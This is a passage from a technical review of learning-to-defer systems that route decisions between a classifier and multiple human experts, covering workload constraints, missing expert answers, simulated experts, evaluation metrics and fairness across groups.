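Suppose three alerts arrive, and analysts A and B have time for one each. The classifier can take any number. With equal error costs, the estimated probabilities of a correct decision are:

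| | Analyst A | Analyst B | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Alert 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Alert 3 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A is the best choice for every alert. Assigning the alerts in order would give alert 1 to A, alert 2 to B and alert 3 to the classifier, for an expected 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.80 = 2.35 correct decisions. The best plan gives alert 1 to B, alert 2 to A and alert 3 to the classifier, for 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.80 = 2.60. This is better because B is only 5 percentage points less accurate than A on alert 1, but 30 points less accurate on alert 2.

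Fees of 0.10 for A and 0.02 for B would produce the same plan. But if A had time for two alerts the next day, the best plan would give A alerts 1 and 2, while alert 1 would still go to B under the old fees. DeCCaF applies its limits only when it assigns a batch, so the bank can change them daily without retraining, for example by setting the limit to zero for an analyst on holiday.

Alves and colleagues used a general-purpose solver from Google and found no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds. With only these constraints, the task is a transportation problem, which fast algorithms can solve exactly.

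The sum that the assigner maximises is flawed when costs are unequal, because the cost weights change the unit of the scores from one case to the next. For fraud probability p, the unit is p + λ(1 − p). With λ = 0.057, this is 0.53 when p is 0.50 but only 0.076 when p is 0.02. Raising the score by 0.10 therefore saves about seven times as much on the first case as on the second, yet the published objective counts both gains equally.

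This makes no difference without workload limits, because the best choice for each case stays the same. But when workloads are limited, the assigner can assign an analyst to the wrong case. Multiplying each score by p + λ(1 − p) would correct this.

### Nine simulated fraud analysts

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. A separate alert model flagged suspicious applications, and only these went to the deferral system. They set the alert model to flag either 5% or 15% of honest applications. At 5%, it caught 52.1% of frauds, so nearly half never reached the analysts, and better assignment could not have caught them.

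The team had nine simulated analysts, each with a base rate of false alarms and of missed frauds. These rates varied with the application's features and the alert model's score, and different features influenced different analysts. Anything that made an analyst more likely to raise a false alarm also made them less likely to miss a fraud. The researchers chose the error rates so that the analysts' average costs were spread around the classifier's.

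Each analyst had a history of about 2,900 alerts. Roughly 11% of alerts were fraudulent at the lower alert rate and 6% at the higher one, so each analyst's history included about 330 or 165 frauds. That is enough to estimate an analyst's overall accuracy on fraud to within 4 to 7 percentage points, but it provides much less evidence about how accuracy depends on the features.

In testing, the analysts and the classifier each had to take a tenth of the alerts, or shares varying randomly around a tenth. Four baselines faced the same alerts:

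- rejecting every flagged application
- letting the classifier decide every case
- assigning cases at random within the limits
- training a separate one-versus-all model on each analyst's records, then sending each case to the highest-scoring party with time left

The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1. Each figure averages 25 runs, and the last column compares DeCCaF with one-versus-all:

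| Honest applications flagged | Cost of a missed fraud, in false alarms | Classifier alone | Random | One-versus-all | DeCCaF | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 6% |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 | 6% |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 8% |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 15% |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 10% |
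| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 7% |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4% without naming the baseline. It is probably one-versus-all, since the rounded figures in the table give an average reduction of 8.8% from that method. Rejecting every alert cost about as much as using the classifier alone when missed frauds were most expensive, and more in the other scenarios.

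In the first scenario, DeCCaF beat one-versus-all in only 52% of runs and random assignment in 56%, so there was no clear winner. In the other five, DeCCaF beat one-versus-all in at least 76% of runs. One-versus-all did no better than random assignment in three of the six scenarios, so a learned router may gain little from records like these.

The largest reduction came when a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a false alarm. It is the hardest to explain, because both methods were worse than chance at distinguishing an analyst's right answers from the wrong ones in that setting. Alves and colleagues suggest that a system can still gain in this situation by choosing well which alerts to leave to the classifier.

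They attribute DeCCaF's advantage to modelling the team jointly. But DeCCaF also assigns the whole batch at once, while one-versus-all fills the analysts' time case by case, as in the 2.35 plan above. Testing both methods with the same assignment procedure would have shown how much each difference contributes.

The paper also notes that if the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that person's measured accuracy will fall and may count against them. It proposes regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide representative data for retraining.

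### Filling in the missing answers

Another approach is to guess each expert's missing answers and then train an ordinary deferral system on the completed records. Mozannar and Sontag tried a simple version in 2020, using a model that predicted whether the expert would be wrong.

Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, developed this into three steps. They first train a network on the true labels so that it represents similar images similarly. They then train a second model to predict from these representations whether the expert would be right, using the few images the expert has labelled and the model's own most confident predictions on the rest. Finally, they generate an artificial expert answer for each image the expert has not labelled, using the true class if the model predicts that the expert would be right and a random wrong class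 if not.

The method needs a true label for every example but only a few answers from the expert. On chest X-rays with real radiologists' readings, six answers per class were enough for every deferral algorithm tested to beat both the classifier and the radiologist. On average, the systems reached 98.96% of the accuracy they had with complete records. For an expert who is right 80% of the time, an accuracy estimate based on six answers alone would have a standard error of 0.16, so most of the information must come from similarities between images.

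Random wrong answers can distort the estimated cost of deferring when some mistakes cost more than others. When Doctor 1 misses a tumour, the answer is pneumonia more than twice as often as clear, but random answers would split these mistakes evenly, at 25% each. With the earlier cost of 10 for calling a tumour clear, the estimated cost of sending Doctor 1 a tumour would rise from 1.85 to 2.75.

Nguyen and colleagues fill in missing expert answers during training instead of beforehand. For each record, their method estimates which party should answer and what each absent expert would have said. It then retrains the router, the classifier and one network per expert on those estimates, and repeats both steps. The records need true labels and an answer from at least one expert.

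The method applies a workload rule between the two steps. The user sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for each party, and the method scales that party's selection probabilities by a common factor until its average share falls within the range. A factor below one discourages using an expert much as a fee would, but nobody has to find the right fee by trial and error.

The next table gives the accuracy averaged over all possible levels of coverage. The naive method ignores experts who didn't answer a record, and the FixMatch method fills in the missing answers beforehand, as Hemmer and colleagues proposed:

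| Dataset | Complete answers | 70% missing: naive | 70% missing: FixMatch | 70% missing: Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 simulated experts | 75.38 | 67.68 | 66.52 | 71.19 |
| Chaoyang, 2 pathologists | 89.49 | 87.09 | 86.92 | 88.41 |
| MiceBone, 8 annotators | 79.58 | 81.31 | 82.55 | 83.10 |

The new method did best on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, filling in the missing answers beforehand was worse than ignoring the gaps. The simulated experts there made random mistakes on half of the 20 broad classes, which Nguyen and colleagues explain breaks the assumption that an expert gives similar images similar labels. On MiceBone, every method did better with most of the answers missing than with all of them present. They attribute this to annotators whose accuracy differed between the training and test images, so MiceBone is a poor test of how much harm missing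 answers do.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how sharing work equally affects accuracy. In a test with three Chaoyang pathologists, where the classifier answered about a quarter of the images, the unrestricted system sent 46% of all images to the most accurate pathologist and was right 97.42% of the time. Equal workloads lowered this to 96.35%. They consider the gain from overloading one expert small, but equal sharing produced about 40% more errors. Whether equal sharing is worthwhile depends on how much an overworked pathologist's accuracy would fall, which the test didn't measure.

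These limits apply on average and are set during training, so a hospital with a new rota would have to retrain the router. But the router can assign each scan as it arrives, while DeCCaF has to wait for a batch, which may be unacceptable for urgent cases.

Sometimes the records also lack verified labels. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) addresses training sets whose only labels come from several fallible annotators, and lets the user set a target for the share of cases that the AI handles alone.

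### Choosing which expert to ask

If the experts are language models, developers can get any missing answer by paying to run the model. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) studies which answers are worth paying for when the true labels are already known.

The two-stage algorithm goes through the training examples one by one and keeps a set of candidate routers whose losses so far are close to the best. For each example, it picks one expert at random and checks how much the candidates disagree about that expert's term in the loss. The more they disagree, the more likely the algorithm is to ask the expert. If the chance of asking was 1 in 25, the answer counts 25 times in training, so the estimated loss is correct on average.

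If the best router has a surrogate loss of zero, the expected number of queries grows no faster than the square root of the number of examples, apart from logarithmic factors. Otherwise, the bound includes a term proportional to the number of examples. The loss is usually above zero, because this surrogate stays positive whenever two experts are right about the same example.

DeSalvo and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten datasets, with one expert per class who was always right on that class and guessed on the others. The algorithm achieved accuracy comparable to that of training with complete answers, using 35–40% of the queries on two-class datasets and less than 30% on datasets with more classes.

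Much of this saving comes from asking at most one expert per example, which cuts the queries to 50% with two experts and to under 4% with 26. The rest comes from using the candidates' disagreement to skip some examples, 20–30% of them on the two-class datasets. The experiments didn't include a comparison with asking one random expert about every example, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate selection helps.

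### When the pool of experts changes

All these methods learn from a fixed team. Dang and colleagues instead consider a system that starts without records and learns while experts come and go. For each input, the system receives a list of available experts and either chooses one or predicts the class itself. It then receives feedback only on whether that choice was right. It never receives predictions from the experts it didn't choose, and when its own prediction is wrong, it generally doesn't learn the correct class.

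The system must sometimes choose an expert at random, because it would otherwise never discover that a neglected expert had improved. In the main experiment, which used 100,000 news articles, half of the first 400 choices were random. The share fell to about 3% by the end and averaged 6% overall. A hospital might find even that share hard to justify, since each random choice may send a patient to the wrong doctor.

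Under some technical assumptions, the system's total excess cost over the best fixed linear rule grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of inputs. At that rate, halving the average excess takes eight times as many inputs. The best fixed rule is also a weak standard when expertise changes. If two doctors swap specialties and nothing in the input reveals it, no fixed rule can work well both before and after the swap.

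The experiment did include such changes. The articles fell into four topics, and each of three simulated experts knew two topics and guessed on the others. The experts' availability varied, and their topics gradually shifted. The first expert, for example, moved from topics 1 and 2 to topics 3 and 4. The researchers report that the experts the system consulted remained highly accurate, and that overall accuracy rose. They also divided the experts' costs, but not the classifier's, by 1.1, which favours deferral.

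A new expert poses a different problem because there are no past answers to learn from. DeCCaF's expertise model identifies analysts by number and has no training data on the new one. *Learning to Defer to a Population* trains the router to adapt to unfamiliar experts. The new expert supplies a small set of answers, and the router looks in that set for examples that resemble the current input. This avoids retraining, but a small set may contain no cases from a rare class. The router then has to infer the new expert's skill on that class from their other answers and from the experts in its training data.

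## How these systems are tested and what the tests show

Few datasets record which person gave which answer, so most tests of deferral systems use simulated experts. The simulation's designer decides what the experts know, and that choice largely determines how hard the routing is.

### Four ways to simulate a specialist

Later papers often reuse a design from Mozannar and Sontag. Their CIFAR-10 expert is always right on images from the first k of the ten classes and picks one of the ten classes at random for any other image. Raising k shows how a system responds to a more knowledgeable expert. For CIFAR-100, they lowered the expert's accuracy on the classes it knows to 94%, to match the best models of the time.

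Random guessing among all ten classes is unrealistic. Someone who recognises every image in classes 0–6 would usually notice that an image from class 7 belongs to none of them. They would then guess among the remaining three classes and be right a third of the time instead of a tenth. Random guessing also makes every wrong answer equally likely, so this design can't test how well a system handles an expert who tends to make one dangerous mistake, such as missing tumours.

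In a second design, experts name only classes from their own domain, as in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), where each expert has 30% of the classes. This removes lucky guesses, but if the domains don't overlap, two experts can never both be right about the same input, unlike real doctors, who agree on most easy scans.

A third gives experts graded accuracy, as with the dog specialists, who were fairly good on all dogs and better on their own breeds. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses ten experts whose sets of mastered classes overlap by a controlled amount. According to the paper, the system rarely defers if the experts are too weak, and the classifier becomes redundant if they are nearly perfect. Designers therefore choose strengths at which deferral can help, so their results don't show how often real teams have such strengths. Many of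 these simulations also draw each expert's mistakes independently, whereas real experts tend to struggle with the same cases. The nested experts of Montreuil and colleagues are an exception, because the weaker ones are right only when the stronger ones are.

The fourth option is to train a model on some of the classes, as *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* did. The model's mistakes then depend on the image, which is more realistic. But its only input is the image, whereas a doctor also knows about the patient. Mao and colleagues trained their expert networks on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN training images. Networks usually do better on images they have already seen, so a router trained on the same images would tend to overestimate those experts.

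### When routing becomes classification

If an expert is right on classes 0–4 and guesses on the others, the router can predict whether the expert is reliable on an image by predicting whether the image belongs to one of classes 0–4. This is an easier version of the classifier's task, which is to predict the exact class, so a network that recognises the classes well can also route well.

Mao and colleagues report that in one of their CIFAR-10 tests, only 3.57% of the images in classes 0–2 went to an expert who guessed on those classes. This shows that the network could tell groups of classes apart, but it is much weaker evidence that a router could learn from a doctor's past answers which cases that doctor handles well.

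The decision to defer should depend on how well the classifier would do, as well as on whether the expert is reliable on the image's class. Mozannar and Sontag tested a router that they trained only to recognise the first k classes, on which the expert was reliable, and that deferred every image it placed in them. This system was on average 1.94 percentage points less accurate than their joint system, which they attribute partly to the router not using the classifier's confidence.

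*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) separates routing from classification in a test on generated points in three clusters. In the first cluster, a straight line separates the two classes. In the other two, the classes are assigned at random, but one expert knows the answers in the second cluster and another expert knows them in the third. No classifier can learn those random labels, but a router can easily learn to identify which cluster a point belongs to.

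A classifier alone got 67% right. The full system, which weights and combines all parties' answers, got 100%, and a version that consulted one party at a time got 91%. Real experts rarely divide up the inputs so neatly, but this test design includes the private information that makes human experts worth consulting.

### Tests with human answers

The main datasets with human answers differ in whether they keep track of who gave each answer:

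| Dataset | Task | Human answers used |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Ten classes, 10,000 photographs | Drawn from about 50 crowdworkers per image |
| Galaxy Zoo | Smooth galaxy or not, 10,000 images | Drawn from 30 annotators per image |
| Hate speech | Hateful, offensive or neither, 25,000 tweets | Drawn from several annotators |
| Chest X-rays | Airspace opacity or not, 4,400 images | Drawn from several experts |
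| Crowdworker tweets | Offensive or not, 1,471 tweets | 170 identified workers, about ten per tweet |
| Chaoyang | Four types of colon tissue | Identified pathologists |

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) used the first four in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*. Drawing one answer at random from a group simulates an average member of that group. If half the readers are excellent on one disease and the other half on another, the average reader is mediocre on both. These tests can therefore show whether a system defers on the right cases, but not whether it chooses the right expert for each one.

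Dang and colleagues turned CIFAR-10H into a test with several experts by dividing its human answers into three groups and adding noise to each group's answers outside four chosen classes. Although the original answers came from people, the classes on which each expert is reliable were therefore mainly the researchers' choice.

Measured accuracy also depends on where the true labels come from. In Galaxy Zoo, the label is the majority answer of the same 30 annotators who serve as the expert. Accuracy therefore measures how often an annotator agrees with the majority, and an annotator who was right when most others were wrong would be marked wrong.

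The Chaoyang results of Liu and colleagues raise a related puzzle. With two pathologists, who were 87% and 91% accurate, the softmax system deferred 46% of the images and had an error rate of only 1.32%. Even if all its errors were on deferred images, the pathologists got fewer than 3% of those images wrong, although their reported accuracies imply error rates of 13% and 9%. The router may have deferred the images they were good at classifying. Alternatively, the test labels may have depended on the pathologists' own answers, or the reported accuracies may have been measured on other images, where the pathologists did worse than on the test set.

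These datasets contain little evidence that different people are good at different classes. The average CIFAR-10H annotator was better on horses than on cats, but this only shows that cats are harder for people in general. Choosing between specialists is worthwhile only if some people are better on cats and others on horses.

For the crowdworker tweets, Keswani and colleagues recorded who gave each answer, but they report accuracy by dialect rather than by class. Individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 98%, with an average of 77% and a standard deviation of 13 points. Each worker labelled at least 50 tweets, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of at most about 6 points. Some workers must therefore really have been better than others.

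The evidence that workers' accuracy differs between dialects is less convincing. Of the 170 workers, 92 were more accurate on tweets that a language model did not classify as African-American English, by an average of 8.5 points, and 75 were more accurate on tweets that it did, by an average of 7.1 points. But a worker equally good at both would show an average gap of about 9 points after labelling 25 tweets of each kind, and about 6 points after 50 of each, so chance could explain most of these gaps. Doctors with different training may well differ more, but showing this would take many answers from each doctor.

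### What each measure leaves out

Papers usually report several of these measures, and each of them can hide a serious fault:

| Measure | Definition | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral loss | Average cost of errors and fees | How much of the cost comes from each |
| System accuracy | Share of inputs answered correctly | Which classes the errors affect, and how much expert time the system used |
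| Coverage | Share of inputs the classifier answers | Whether it kept the right ones |
| Classifier accuracy on kept inputs | Share of the classifier's final answers that are right | How many hard inputs it passed on |
| Deferral shares | Share of inputs each expert receives | Whether they were the right inputs for that expert |
| Per-class error | Error rate for each true class | Which wrong answers the system gave |
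| Calibration of estimated expert accuracy | Average gap between estimated and actual accuracy | Whether the estimates distinguish one input from another |
| Distance from ideal routing | Deferral loss minus that of the Bayes-optimal rule | Which decisions caused the excess |

To measure calibration, researchers group inputs with similar estimates and compare the average estimate in each group with the share the expert got right. In the earlier ten-class example, Expert 1 was right 73% of the time overall. A system that estimated 73% for every image would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would be useless for deciding which images to send.

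Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10H results show why coverage belongs beside accuracy:

| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier accuracy on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training with missing human answers filled in | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.20% |
| Joint training, then fine-tuning on the human answers | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% |
| Separate models of the classifier's and human's confidence | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% |

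The first system's classifier handled only half of the images, presumably the easier ones, which may be why it seems by far the best. The first system's error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than the third system's, and its deferral rate was 27.8 points higher. If a mistake costs 1, the third system therefore has the lower total cost whenever a human answer costs more than about 0.043.

Montreuil and colleagues' test with a specialist for rare inputs shows how coverage and deferral shares can mislead. The system trained with PiCCE had a coverage of 82.1%, close to the ideal 85%, but it never chose the specialist. Another system, which never deferred, was more accurate, at 85.2%. The system trained with the softmax surrogate sent every rare input to the specialist, as it should, but it was the least accurate, at 55.4%, because it also deferred most of the inputs that the classifier should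 have kept.

### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Suppose a hospital tests two systems on 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 600 are clear, 300 show pneumonia and 100 show a tumour. As before, telling a tumour patient that the lungs are clear costs 10, and any other mistake costs 1. The systems make these errors:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear scans called diseased | 70 | 30 |
| Pneumonias misdiagnosed | 25 | 30 |
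| Tumours called pneumonia | 3 | 10 |
| Tumours called clear | 2 | 30 |
| Total errors | 100 | 100 |
| Total cost | 118 | 370 |

A and B are both 90% accurate, but B's mistakes cost more than three times as much as A's. The error rates for each class show part of the problem, since A misses 5% of tumours and B misses 40%.

Per-class error rates are still not enough to compare the systems. If B had called all 40 of its missed tumours pneumonia, those rates would be the same, but its total cost would fall to 100, less than A's. The hospital therefore needs the confusion matrix of the whole system and the number of scans each doctor read.

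### Comparisons that show whether routing helps

A deferral system can be accurate because its experts are accurate, even if its routing doesn't help. To measure whether the routing helps, a test should compare the system with the classifier alone, the best single expert answering everything, and random deferral at the same rate.

The CIFAR-10H test allows a rough version of all three. The classifier alone would get about 90.5% right, judging by Mozannar and Sontag's main CIFAR-10 test, and the simulated annotator got 95.2%. Random deferral of 48.33% of the images should then give

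0.5167 × 90.5% + 0.4833 × 95.2% = 92.8%.

The best system was 96.3% accurate, so choosing which images to defer added about 3.5 percentage points. It was only about 1 point more accurate than asking the annotator about every image, but it needed half as many human answers. The system with separate confidence models was no more accurate than the annotator alone, but it needed only a fifth of the answers.

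With several experts, another useful baseline keeps the router's decisions about when to defer but chooses the expert at random, which shows how much the choice of expert contributes. Dang and colleagues used a similar baseline, in which the classifier answers if its confidence is at least 0.5 and a random available expert answers otherwise. Because this baseline also uses its own rule for when to defer, the difference between it and their system may reflect both when each defers and which expert it chooses.

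The fourth comparison is with a router that is given the true probabilities and can therefore follow the Bayes-optimal rule. Researchers can calculate its loss exactly only for simulated data. In their hate speech test, Mozannar and Sontag approximated it with a router that was given the expert's true accuracy on each dialect but used estimated class probabilities. For the expert who was weaker on African-American English, the system with this router was 93.22% accurate, compared with 92.91% for their joint system, so better routing could have improved accuracy only slightly.

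Many papers compare their router with an "oracle" that no real router can match, because the oracle is given the true label and picks someone who got it right.

The rare-specialist test shows how large the difference can be. The classifier is right on 90% of the ordinary inputs, and the specialist is right on 75% of the rare ones, so the best possible router gets

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.75 = 87.75%.

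If the classifier's mistakes are independent of the experts', at least one party is right on about 94.8% of inputs. A paper that measured its router against this figure would report a gap of at least 7 points that training could not close. The 9.8-point gap on Covertype, the forest dataset, is also measured against a choice made with hindsight, so it isn't clear how much of it a better router could close.

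### Measuring the effect of deferring

Palomba and colleagues argue that system accuracy doesn't show how much a person improves the answers on the cases deferred to them. They use a method from medical and policy research that defines the effect of a treatment as the difference between the outcomes with and without it. Here the treatment is deferral, and the outcome is whether the final answer is right.

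If developers can run the classifier on deferred inputs as well, they have both outcomes for each of them. The average effect is simply the human's accuracy on those inputs minus the classifier's. It is related to the usual measure by

gain in system accuracy = share deferred × average effect on deferred inputs.

If deferring 10% of inputs raises a system's overall accuracy by 2 points, accuracy on the deferred inputs rises by 20 points.

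The researchers trained seven published methods on each dataset at several levels of coverage and examined the most accurate one. On CIFAR-10H, deferring every image raised accuracy by 1.9 points, while deferring about 10% of the images raised accuracy on those images by 26.5 points. By the formula, the second policy raised system accuracy by about 2.7 points, a larger gain than the first policy's with a tenth of the human work. The effects on the hate speech dataset were similar, at 1.9 and 29.5 points. On Galaxy Zoo, deferring more than 30% of the images lowered accuracy, and the gains from deferring 10% or 20% were not statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

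This effect is the ordinary gain divided by the share of inputs deferred, so it adds no information if a paper already reports both. The method is more useful when the classifier's answers to deferred inputs are missing, for example because the system's owner won't release them to an auditor. Most systems defer an input when a score passes a threshold. Inputs just above and just below the threshold should be about equally hard, so a *regression discontinuity* design estimates the effect of deferring from the jump in accuracy between them.

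If the jump is positive, people do better than the classifier at the threshold and the system should defer more. If it is negative, the system should defer less. On synthetic data, the estimated jump was −36 points at 20% coverage, where the system deferred too much, and +49 points at 60% coverage, where it deferred too little. It was close to zero at 40–50% coverage, where accuracy was highest. On the real datasets, most estimates were not statistically significant, partly because few test cases lay near the threshold.

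This design assumes that the accuracy of both parties changes smoothly around the threshold. The assumption fails if doctors take extra care over a case because the system deferred it. Palomba and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which telling people about the deferral affected their accuracy on some cases. Tests on old records miss such effects because people gave the answers in those records without a deferral system.

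The framework also covers only one expert. With several, the hospital would need to know how the doctors who weren't chosen would have answered, and a live system doesn't collect those answers. The randomly assigned cases that Alves and colleagues recommend would help fill this gap.

### Bias across groups of people

A system can treat groups less equally than either the classifier or the expert would alone. Mozannar and Sontag measured how often each flagged harmless tweets, and calculated the gap as the rate for tweets in African-American English minus the rate for other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both dialects. When the system deferred to whichever was more confident, the gap rose to 0.449.

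A made-up example shows how deferral can widen the gap between dialects. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 40 of 100 harmless tweets in African-American English and 17 of 100 in the other dialect, while the expert wrongly flags 10% of either kind. If the classifier is overconfident about African-American English, the router may leave all of those tweets to the classifier but defer the 17 in the other dialect that the classifier would have flagged. The expert then wrongly flags about 2 of those 17, while the 40 mistakes on African-American English remain. The gap grows from 23 percentage points to about 38 because deferral removed mistakes from only one group.

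The opposite can happen too. With an expert who was less accurate on the other tweets, the system's gap fell to 0.151, even though this expert's own gap was larger, at 0.084. Tests therefore need to cover the combined system as well as the classifier and experts separately.

Keswani and colleagues tried to reduce such gaps during training. Their system can combine answers from several people on the same tweet. One version, which they call minimax-fair, minimises the loss of whichever group is worse off. They tested it with 20 simulated experts, 15 of them less accurate on African-American English and 5 less accurate on other tweets, and then with the real crowdworkers. Accuracy on other tweets comes first in each cell, followed by accuracy on African-American English:

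| Method | Simulated experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 86% / 96% | 76% / 80% |
| Joint training | 89% / 97% | 87% / 83% |
| Minimax-fair training | 98% / 97% | 87% / 83% |

Minimax-fair training almost removed the accuracy gap between the two groups when the experts were simulated, but with crowdworkers it performed no differently from ordinary joint training. Both methods raised accuracy for both groups there, but the 4-point gap reversed instead of shrinking. The standard errors were 2 to 5 points, so even the reversal is uncertain.

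Simple baselines also did well in these tests. With the simulated experts, an older crowdsourcing method that picks a few of the most accurate people and asks them about everything reached 97% and 95% accuracy. With the crowdworkers, a majority vote of the roughly ten people who labelled each tweet was about 87% accurate overall, compared with 85% for the trained system. When the system could consult only some of the 170 workers, it needed about 60 to match the classifier alone. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they had too few past answers from each worker to learn how the workers differed.

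Palomba and colleagues compared the effect of deferral on male and female patients in the chest X-ray data. The effect reached 26.2 points for men when the system deferred 20% of the images. It was smaller for women and not statistically different from zero, and the researchers conclude that deferral benefits men but not women.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The effect for all patients at that coverage was 20.9 points, so if half of the deferred patients were women, the effect for them was about 16 points. With only about 880 test images, roughly 176 of them deferred, a real benefit of that size could easily miss the paper's strict significance threshold. To show that deferral helps one sex more, the researchers would have to test the difference between the two effects directly, preferably with many more patients.
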